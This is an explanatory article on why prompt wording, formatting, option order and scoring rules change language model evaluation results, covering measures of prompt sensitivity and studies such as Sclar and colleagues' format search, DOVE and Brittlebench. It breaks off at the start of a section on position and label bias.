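# Why the effects of prompt wording, formatting and option order on language models are hard to predict

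## What a configuration is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to follow. Researchers study these models, for example by testing how accurately they answer medical questions or which political opinions appear in their replies. They also use them as tools, for instance to sort thousands of news articles by topic. Both kinds of work need a written question for the model and a procedure that turns the reply into data. The configuration is everything that a researcher fixes before the model answers: the model itself, the prompt and its layout, the order of any answer options, the worked examples, the sampling settings and the rule for scoring replies.

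Some of these choices look too trivial to report, yet they can change the results greatly. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that deleting the colons after two field labels raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, from 4% to 83% on one classification task. Changes that look substantial can also have little effect. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), models judged when an online discussion needed a moderator to step in. Their judgments stayed broadly the same across five versions of the instructions, even though two versions explicitly warned against stepping in too often.

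### From a prompt to a recorded answer

The prompt is the text that the researcher sends. Software cuts it into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks, spaces) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A stray space can change where the cuts fall, so two prompts that look alike on the page may reach the model as different strings of numbers. For every token in the vocabulary the model then computes a score $z$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

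$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the sampling temperature. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. If the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4 at $T=1$, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at $T=0.5$. At $T=0$, which by convention means always taking the most likely token, the software picks "Yes" every time.

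Researchers often choose temperature 0 so that any difference between two replies must come from the prompts. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*. But the setting distorts the measured size of an effect. A rewording that lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the recorded answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer unchanged. Temperature 0 hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. It also does not guarantee identical replies, because providers process requests in batches, which can alter the result.

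Prompts often add other material to the instruction and question, such as few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the real item. Sclar and colleagues' prompts contained an instruction, some solved items in a fixed layout, and then the new item in the same layout with its answer field left blank. A prompt may also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Thinking models produce such reasoning at length as a result of their training. The model computes each new token from the text before it, including its own reasoning, so an early difference can carry through to the final answer.

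A scoring rule then turns the reply into a data point. This is difficult, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, because one answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the very models under test. Researchers work around this by offering fixed options, matching the reply against a reference text, comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option, or asking a second model or a person to grade the reply. Comparing probabilities is often impossible with commercial models because their providers may not release them.

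*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of governments that work on AI testing, adds four choices to these: how much reasoning a thinking model may do, whether safeguards are switched on, how many times each question is run, and how the runs are combined into a score. The guide also tells evaluators to record which company served the model, since a company may run it with a shorter context or in a compressed form, which can change how it performs.

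### The configuration as part of an instrument

An LLM-based measurement instrument is a model plus a configuration, used to produce labels, ratings, survey answers or rates of some behaviour. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes benchmark tests as "a common measurement instrument". Like other instruments, they should be reliable, meaning that they give the same result again when the thing measured has not changed, and valid, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech. Its estimates may be very precise, but they will still miss part of what toxicity is. Repetition alone can expose poor reliability, but checking validity takes outside evidence, such as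 answer keys or human labels.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) shows how low reliability can be. It compared the scores that models from seven providers gave to the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts, which the scores were supposed to measure. Much of the rest depended on which model did the scoring.

A good instrument should satisfy two expectations. Changes to the prompt that keep the meaning should leave the answer alone, and changes in meaning that bear on the answer should move it. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, write the first expectation in terms of probabilities. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two versions of a prompt with the same intent and $y_1$ is the reply to $x_1$, then

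$$P(y_1 \mid x_1) \approx P(y_1 \mid x_2).$$

Most studies of prompt sensitivity test only this half. It is not enough by itself, because a model that replied "A" to everything would pass.

The test also depends on which changes count as meaning-preserving. Informally, a change counts if a careful human reader would call it the same question, but researchers need a criterion they can check. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that a change leave the correct answer the same and remove no information needed to reach it. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so this criterion does not directly apply to them. Kamal and colleagues instead required each variant to keep the intended task. The choice of which variants to include can determine the result. Messing tested models on a multiple-choice exam with five prompts and dropped one because it lacked the instruction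 to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on and were cut off. Wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score across the remaining four prompts. It would have explained 70% if Messing had kept the fifth prompt and marked the cut-off replies wrong.

### Four measures on an invented table

Suppose a researcher asks two models, X and Y, ten multiple-choice questions, each worded in four ways (P1 to P4) that mean the same thing. The data below are invented.

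| Question | Correct | X, P1 | X, P2 | X, P3 | X, P4 | Y, P1 | Y, P2 | Y, P3 | Y, P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | C | A | C | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | D | D | B | B | D | D | A | D | A |
| 7 | C | A | C | C | A | C | D | C | D |
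| 8 | B | C | B | C | B | B | A | B | A |
| 9 | D | D | D | A | A | C | C | C | C |
| 10 | A | B | C | B | D | D | D | D | D |
| Number correct | | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

**Spread** is the highest minus the lowest score that one model gets across a set of equivalent configurations. With $m(p_i)$ for the score under prompt $p_i$,

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i) - \min_i m(p_i).$$

Model X has a spread of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and model Y has a spread of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The spread can grow but never shrink as a researcher tries more prompts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks, so spreads from studies that tried different numbers of prompts are not comparable.

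**Consistency** is the share of prompt variants on which a model gives its most common answer to an item. Kamal and colleagues compute it for each question $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i},$$

where $n_i(y)$ counts how often answer $y$ appears and $N_i$ is the number of variants. Model X scores 1 on questions 1 to 4 and 0.5 on the other six, an average of 0.70. Model Y scores 0.5 on questions 6 to 8 and 1 everywhere else, an average of 0.85. So Y has three times the spread of X and is nevertheless the more consistent of the two. It even gives the same wrong answers to questions 9 and 10 every time, which is reliability without validity.

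The columns for X under P1 and P2 show how this can happen. Both contain seven correct answers, but half the answers differ. Under P2, the model gets questions 5 and 6 wrong instead of right, gets 7 and 8 right instead of wrong, and gives a different wrong answer to question 10. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data from 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, the majority answer across paraphrases was exactly as accurate as the answer to the original wording, yet the two disagreed on 23% of the questions. The study sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these disagreements are between an error and a refusal to guess. Such offsetting changes may be harmless to someone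 who wants only the average, but they are errors for anyone who uses the individual answers, for instance as labels for particular documents.

Consistency is a blunt measure, because it looks only at the most common answer. Model X gets 0.5 on question 5, where it alternates between two answers, and also on question 10, where it gives three. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use entropy instead, which grows as answers scatter. Scaled to run from 0 to 1 and applied to the answers in the table, it gives 0.5 for question 5 and 0.75 for question 10. (They also use the word "consistency" for something else, the similarity of a model's predictions for different items of the same class.) Chatterjee and colleagues go a step further down and compare probabilities, averaging over all pairs of $N$ prompts:

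$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{P(y_j\mid x_i)}{P(y_j\mid x_j)}\right|$$

where $y_j$ is the reply to prompt $x_j$ and $L_j$ its length in tokens. This index registers a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 even when the reply stays the same, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

**Rank correlation** concerns whether prompts affect different models alike. Rank the four prompts by score for each model, letting ties share the average rank, and correlate the ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$:

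$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2 \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

X does best with P1 and P2, so its ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5. Y's ranks are 1.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 3.5. This gives $\rho = 0$, so knowing which prompts work well for X doesn't help in choosing one for Y.

The same formula can instead compare the models' ranking under one prompt with their ranking under another. With two models, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and between P1 and P2 it is −1, because Y leads under P1 and X leads under P2. The correlation can be high even when scores change, because all the models can rise together and keep their order. *AlienBench* (2026), a test that asks models to invent creatures and rates the creatures' novelty, therefore reports the average change in score alongside the correlation. The average score of one model it tested, Mistral Large 4, ranged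 from 5.16 to 7.97 depending on the wording.

**The noise floor** is how much answers vary when exactly the same prompt runs again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the simplest version: run the whole test $K$ times, record the average scores $\bar A_1, \dots, \bar A_K$, and take their standard deviation,

$$\text{noise floor} = \operatorname{std}(\bar A_1, \dots, \bar A_K).$$

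For single answers, the equivalent is consistency across reruns. If four runs of P1 gave model X a consistency of 0.95, most of the drop to 0.70 would be due to wording. If they also gave 0.70, the table would contain no evidence of a prompt effect. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* uses this design, comparing five versions of the instructions with five runs of the original. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) similarly computes one standard deviation over 10 reruns and another over 30 prompt variants.

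Without repeated runs of each prompt, researchers can mistake chance variation for an effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they call their estimate of the prompt's share of the variance an upper bound. The size of this risk depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%, so a difference between single replies to two prompts would mostly have reflected chance.

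Wang separates this from another source of randomness, the choice of questions. A score of 0.7 on ten questions has a standard error of about 0.14, so a real study could not rank X and Y from a table this small.

### Sensitivity, unpredictability and changed conclusions

Discussions of prompt effects often run three claims together, although each needs its own evidence.

An output is sensitive if some meaning-preserving change shifts it by more than the noise floor. A claim of sensitivity applies only to a particular model, task and set of changes, and it can be false. For example, when Messing had three models judge whether chatbot replies were safe, the wording of the judging prompt by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating.

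Calling the direction of an effect unpredictable is a stronger claim than calling the model sensitive. A model that always favoured the first option in a list would be highly sensitive to order, but anyone who knew this could predict how reordering the options would shift its answers. Unpredictability comes largely from interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. In Messing's safety ratings, the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4% of the variance. A wording that made one judge stricter did not make the others stricter, so wording had almost no effect on average.

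Some conclusions are more sensitive to the prompt than others. In the invented table, "both models do better than guessing" holds under all four prompts, but "Y is better than X" holds under only two. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change, such as added typos or quotation marks, altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, including small swaps between neighbours. In tests without few-shot examples, the rankings before and after the change correlated at about 0.9 for extra spaces around punctuation or split words, and at about 0.65 for quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Faghih and colleagues still judged accuracy on the original wording to be a sound guide to which of their models were stronger overall, despite the flipped answers. Their models' scores were probably too far apart for a change of a few points to reorder many of them. On one of the four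 question sets, the scores ranged from 17% to 76%.

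## Formatting, and how answers are scored

Formatting is the clearest case of a change that preserves meaning, since nobody would think a question had changed because its label read "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage". Most later work starts from the 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues, which is the source of the colon example. They tested Llama-2 in three sizes, two versions of a small open model called Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all now old. Researchers disagree about how much of what the study found still holds with better scoring, clearer prompts and newer models.

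### A search through equivalent formats

The study first had to settle which formats count as equivalent, and it did so with a grammar. The basic unit is a field, made up of a label $d$ such as "Passage", a separator $s$ such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text:

$$\text{field}(d, s, f) = f(d)\; s\; [\text{text}]$$

The function $f$ may change only the capitalisation of the label. Other rules join fields with a spacing string, such as a line break, and build numbered lists like "Option (A): ..., Option (B): ...". Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same labels, so "Passage: ... Answer: ..." can become "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...", but "Passage" cannot become "Text". If a format renumbers the options from A and B to I and II, the software makes the same change in the instruction. Further rules exclude odd combinations, but a few of those that remain,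 such as a double colon after every label, are rare in real prompts.

Sclar and colleagues applied the grammar to 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice tasks and 34 were other kinds of classification. Each prompt included one or five solved examples. The examples and their order stayed fixed, so only the format varied. The main scoring method recorded the valid answer to which the model gave the highest probability. This involves no sampling, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the differences.

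Trying hundreds of formats on every item is expensive, so the study also introduced a search procedure, FormatSpread. It treats each format like a slot machine with an unknown payout rate and uses a method called Thompson sampling to decide which one to try next. For format $i$, the software counts the correct answers $S_i$ among the $N_i$ items tried so far. In each round it draws a random guess at the format's accuracy:

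$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$$

The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a starting guess, taken from the accuracy of the task's original format. The software picks the format with the highest draw, tests it on a small batch of new items and updates the counts. Draws for a format with few trials vary widely, so it still gets tested sometimes, while a format with a long record of poor results is almost never tested. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst, for which the software picks the lowest draw instead. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, or 160 per format on average, the procedure estimated the spread to within one point of its true value. Dividing the evaluations evenly among the formats gave an estimate within four points.

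With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. The median describes a typical task better, though later papers usually quote the 76. Larger models were also sensitive to format: the wider search over 320 formats gave Llama-2-70B a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models' spreads could differ greatly on the same task. When sorting short passages into four kinds of stereotype, Llama-2-70B scored 4% with its worst format and 84% with its best, while GPT-3.5 scored 80% and 85%.

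The colon example comes from the stereotype task too. Sclar and colleagues scored the same two formats in two ways, once by comparing probabilities and once by letting the model write and checking whether the reply began with the right label:

| Format | Most probable label | Start of the written reply |
|---|---|---|
| `passage:[text]`, line break, `answer:[text]` | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| `passage [text]`, line break, `answer [text]` | 82.6% | 33.2% |

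Random guessing among four labels would give 25%, so an accuracy of 4.3% means that the format with colons systematically led the model to rank wrong labels highest. Yet the same format did better by 28 points when the model wrote its answer out, so it makes little sense to say that colons hurt this model on this task. The two figures for the colon format are also hard to reconcile, because a label that the model writes freely should usually be the most probable of the four as well. One possible cause is that, after a colon with no space behind it, the model would write a label that starts with a space, while the software looks up the probability of the label without one.

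### Predicting the better format

Even if accuracy varies widely between formats, the best format might be predictable. The simplest way to predict it would be a rule about one feature, for instance that capitals lower accuracy. To look for such rules, Sclar and colleagues scored 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with Llama-2-7B, grouped them by one feature at a time and compared the accuracies. In the table below, two values of a feature differ weakly if the middle halves of their accuracies do not overlap, and strongly if the full ranges, excluding outliers, do not overlap either.

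| Feature | Median spread (points) | Tasks with a weak difference | Tasks with a strong difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after a field label | 13.2 | 43% | 22% |
| Numbering style of a list (A, 1, i) | 17.3 | 45% | 10% |
| Spacing between fields | 14.4 | 29% | 1% |
| Casing of labels | 18.8 | 3% | 0% |
| Brackets around list numbers | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Separator between "Option" and its number | 23.8 | 0% | 0% |

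Casing and the separator inside list labels are associated with the largest spreads but have almost no predictive value. The separator after a field label has the smallest spread and is the best predictor, though it made a strong difference on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Formatting features probably predict poorly because their effects depend on what surrounds them. On one task, scores were 10 points higher with lower-case labels than with capitals, while on another they were 7 points higher with capitals than with ordinary capitalisation. The correlation between prompt length and spread was also close to zero.

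Improving a format step by step works only if accuracy changes fairly smoothly from one format to the next. Sclar and colleagues tested this on 24 tasks with 300 chains of three formats each, in which every format differs from the one before by a single edit. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and in 33.6% for the others. Random ordering would give 33.3%, because three different numbers rise twice or fall twice in two of their six possible orders. When the order is random, an edit that follows an improvement is twice as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it further.

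The test also bears on whether formatting effects are separable, meaning that each choice has the same effect whatever the rest of the prompt looks like. If they were, accuracy would rise twice or fall twice in about 50% of chains that edit two different features. A result of 33% is evidence against separability, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the study scored each format on only 250 items, and 76% of single edits moved accuracy by less than five points under the scoring rule in use. If most edits have almost no effect, the small differences that remain depend largely on which items were sampled, and such chance differences would also produce 33.3%. The test therefore cannot distinguish formatting effects that are irregular throughout from a pattern in which most edits have little effect and a few have large ones.

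Good formats did not reliably carry over between models either. If one format beat another with Llama-2-7B, it also did so with Llama-2-13B 57% of the time and with Falcon-7B 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Even Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on only 61% of format pairs. As a result, which model scored higher could depend on the format. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

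### Tuning one choice at a time

A much larger dataset, *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a prompt's effect doesn't depend entirely on the combination of its features, so a researcher looking for a good prompt may not have to test whole prompts. Habba, Arviv and colleagues combined six ways of numbering the options, seven separators, six option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no solved examples or five, which makes 6,552 versions of every question. They ran them on 100 questions from each of 78 datasets with several small open models and published 250 million outputs. To score a reply, they treated the option closest to it in meaning as the model's answer.

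The models were as clearly sensitive to the prompt here as in the earlier study. With everything else averaged out, phrasing changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by eight points. OLMo, another 7B model, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Position bias may explain some of that range, because one of the option orders always put the correct answer first. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores but did not eliminate it.

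Habba and colleagues then simulated a researcher who can afford only a limited number of observations and wants the best prompt without solved examples. One strategy is to pick the whole prompt with the best observed score. Another is to take each choice separately, average over everything else and pick the best value. This second strategy finds the best prompt if accuracy follows a sum of separate effects:

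$$\text{Acc}(d_1, d_2, d_3, d_4) \approx \mu + a_1(d_1) + a_2(d_2) + a_3(d_3) + a_4(d_4)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average accuracy and $a_k(d_k)$ is how much setting choice $k$ to value $d_k$ raises or lowers it. Tuning each choice separately did as well as fitting this formula by linear regression, and better than picking the best whole prompt, which became reliable only after tens of millions of samples.

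The separate effects are large enough to be useful, but this doesn't show that interactions are small. Choosing each part of the prompt separately has a big statistical advantage, because each phrasing appears in one observation out of 13 and each whole prompt in only one out of 3,276. With little data, the whole prompt that scores highest is mostly a lucky one. The simulation also looked for the best prompt across all the datasets, so cases where a format helps on one task and hurts on another largely cancelled out. Sclar and colleagues looked at one task at a time, where such effects don't cancel. Some of the gain may also come from putting the correct option first, which a researcher can't do without knowing the answers.

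Even a real average effect is a poor guide to how a model will answer a particular question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models from two families and found that the interaction between phrasing and item accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in results on individual items. The share exceeded 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all items. Tuning the template separately for each model can therefore improve the average score, but it will not reveal which answers would change under another template. The tuning also has to be repeated for each new model. In DOVE, Greek numerals were the best option labels for OLMoE but the third best for Mistral-7B.

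The effects of heavier changes are not additive. Romanou and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one test after applying pairs of changes such as typos, extra spaces and quotation marks. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone, and the result depended on which change was applied first.

### Blaming the scoring rule

The reversal of the colon effect suggests a different possible cause, the way answers are scored. As an invented example, suppose that after a multiple-choice question the next token is "The" with probability 0.97, "A" with probability 0.0004 and "B" with probability 0.0003. If allowed to write a full answer, the model would write "The correct answer is B". A scoring rule that compares only the option letters records "A". If a layout change swapped the probabilities of "A" and "B", the recorded answer would change to "B", even though the model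 would still write the same sentence.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates, which varied the wording of the instruction, the way of asking for an answer and the option labels. They scored the replies in two ways. For the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared option probabilities. The other method gave a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the full reply, and had it mark the reply right or wrong.

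On the school science test ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9B open model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates when answers were scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of models was also more consistent across templates under the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models in the study, and the results of a check by human raters on Gemma-2's answers.

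| Test | Rank correlation, option probabilities | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates (human raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Other evidence supports the objection. When Sclar and colleagues scored written replies by matching their first words, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. For the Falcon models, accuracy was almost perfectly correlated (above 0.93) with the share of replies that named any valid option. The format affected whether the models answered the question more than whether they answered correctly. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports much the same from 140,000 replies by four newer models to seven tasks. Differences in accuracy between formats depended heavily on whether the software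 could extract an answer. Automatic scoring can avoid this problem. For the mathematics test MATH, Hua and colleagues used a matching rule that recognises equivalent expressions, and it gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

But the human check also limits the objection. For each test, raters marked the answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correctness was identical across templates for only 52% of the questions. The other 24 questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Because people read and marked these answers, a scoring rule can't explain the differences. Across all six tests, correctness was identical for 73% of the questions. The study emphasizes that the raters' marks still agreed well across templates, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.67 on GPQA, where 1 would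 be perfect.

Both readings have some merit. Identical correctness under 12 templates is a strict standard, since a single deviation is enough to fail it. A 9B model probably guesses at many GPQA questions, and guesses change easily. However, the measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another. The clearest pattern in the data is the one Faghih and colleagues found with paraphrases, where the average stays nearly constant while individual answers flip in both directions.

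Using a judge does not fully stabilize the rankings either. On GPQA, the correlation was still only 0.50 for the four open models. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, presumably because they were far enough ahead that they seldom changed places with the small ones. The results also depend on which model is the judge. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the models tested, varied four times as much across templates on ARC-Challenge when it graded itself (a standard deviation of 0.020) as when GPT-4o-mini graded it (0.005).

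Whether this makes prompt sensitivity an artefact depends on what is being measured. A researcher testing Gemma-2's knowledge of science should discard the variation across prompts that comes from scoring by option probabilities. But if a researcher labels 10,000 documents by comparing label probabilities, the scoring rule is part of the configuration, and errors will end up in the data whether the model or the scoring rule caused them.

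### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of the sensitivity to the prompts that studies use. Many studies of sensitivity use minimal prompts in the style of the original GPT-3 paper, which give the model a text to continue without stating the task. For example, a minimal prompt for classifying whether a film review is positive consists of the review followed by "All in all, the film was". An instruction prompt names the task and lists the permitted labels.

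The study compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on sentiment, news topics, emotions and multiple-choice questions. It used five small models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points on average across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 across the instruction prompts. The instruction prompts raised average accuracy by only about three points, so their main benefit was making accuracy more stable.

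The label probabilities help to explain why. Under minimal prompts, the labels typically had probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$, and the most probable tokens were irrelevant to the task. Comparing such small probabilities still picks out one label, but the choice is often arbitrary. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was weaker for Llama-3.2-3B (0.53) and Llama-2-13B (0.34), which sometimes scored well even when the labels had tiny probabilities.

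Better scoring would probably not fix all of this. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. On multiple-choice questions, these classifiers were about ten points less accurate when the model had received a minimal prompt. The minimal prompt had apparently degraded the model's processing before it produced an answer.

This argument also raises doubt about the older findings. Neither "My feedback to the film is" nor "In summary, the film was" is clearly a question, so it isn't clear that they are the same question, and a model that responds to them differently is not necessarily being inconsistent.

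Still, clear instructions did not always help. On the news-topic task, every model did worse with instruction prompts than with minimal ones. The base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B did worse with instruction prompts on all three classification tasks. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the ten instruction prompts for the multiple-choice tests resemble one another and so will naturally give similar results. All ten ask for a single letter and end in "Answer:", whereas the minimal ones range from "Please answer the following question" to "Everything points to". Vague prompts also cannot explain the spreads that Sclar and colleagues found, since their prompts contained an instruction and at least one solved example.

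### Newer models

Formatting has also had extreme effects on models released since Llama-2. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by up to 23% in either direction for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and larger models were no less sensitive. The choice of character could put any of the models in first place. Naming the separator in the prompt made the results less sensitive to that choice, which fits the idea that models do worse when they have to infer how a prompt is organised.

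Scoring rules like those Hua and colleagues criticise cannot explain every large effect. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a 7B model wrote programs for HumanEval, a coding test that runs each program to see whether it works. The share that worked ranged from 0% to 34% depending on the whitespace at the end of the prompt. Two endings, a space with a line break and a double line break, reduced it to nearly zero. Such endings can change how the text is split into tokens at the point where the model has to continue.

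More capable models seem to be less sensitive to layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was always best, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it.

The broadest recent test is Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, and it partly answers both objections. Its multiple-choice prompts state the task, let the model reason first and ask for the final letter inside a tag. The scoring software reads only that letter. The models include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models from 2025, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. The table shows how many points of accuracy these two models and two open ones lost, averaged over six tests with no solved examples in the prompts. Negative numbers are gains.

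| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks before and after | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Line breaks before and after | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Different sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −1.8 |

Commercial models lose little accuracy when only the layout changes, far less than the 78 points in the colon example. However, adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B. Typos hurt every model, but the default setting alters about half the words. Experts and a judge model found that the questions nearly always remained answerable. Still, few people type that badly, so the loss from ordinary carelessness is probably smaller.

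The GPT-5 column should be read with some caution. Most changes lowered GPT-5's score by 3.6 to 5.7 points, including careful paraphrases that barely affected Claude Opus 4.5. The exceptions were typos and the deletion of small words like "the", which lowered it more, and characters added at the ends of the prompt, which had almost no effect. Such similar losses from such different changes could reflect real brittleness, or some unnoticed difference between batches of runs. Each prompt was run only once, so the losses can't be compared with the normal variation between identical runs.

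Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y \mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is large if the same question goes from right to wrong as the prompt changes. It is the average of $q(1-q)$ over all questions, where $q$ is the share of prompts under which the model gets a question right. In the invented table, models X and Y are both right 65% of the time, so the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for each. X gets five of the ten questions right under exactly half the prompts, so its second term is 0.125, or 55% of the total. Y has three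 such questions, so its second term is 0.075, or 33%. By this measure X is more brittle than Y, although its spread is only a third of Y's.

In the real data, the upper bound on the prompt's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

With chain-of-thought reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 made far fewer errors, but the loss caused by the three most harmful word-level changes only fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

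Prompt formatting can also make a model write code that doesn't run. Romanou and colleagues split some words in the HumanEval prompts with stray spaces, and the models copied the spaces into their code. One program had the right logic but could not run because it contained the line `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`.

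## The order and labels of answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question and the symbols that label them often affect a language model's answer, though neither should. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, while label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its symbol, such as "A". It is impossible to tell the two apart from an ordinary question, because the option labelled "A" always comes first.

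### Separating position from label

In a simplified picture, the score that a model gives to the letter of an option $o$ at position $r$ with label $d$ is a sum of three terms:

$$z = u(o) + b(d) + c(r)$$

Here $u$ depends on the content of the option, $b$ on its label and $c$ on its position. Label bias may come from the training text. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, suggest that models favour common symbols over rare ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found no consistent pattern of label bias among models of different sizes trained on the same data. Position bias may arise because a model processes each option in light of the text before it, which includes all the other options when it reaches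 the last one but none of them when it reads the first.

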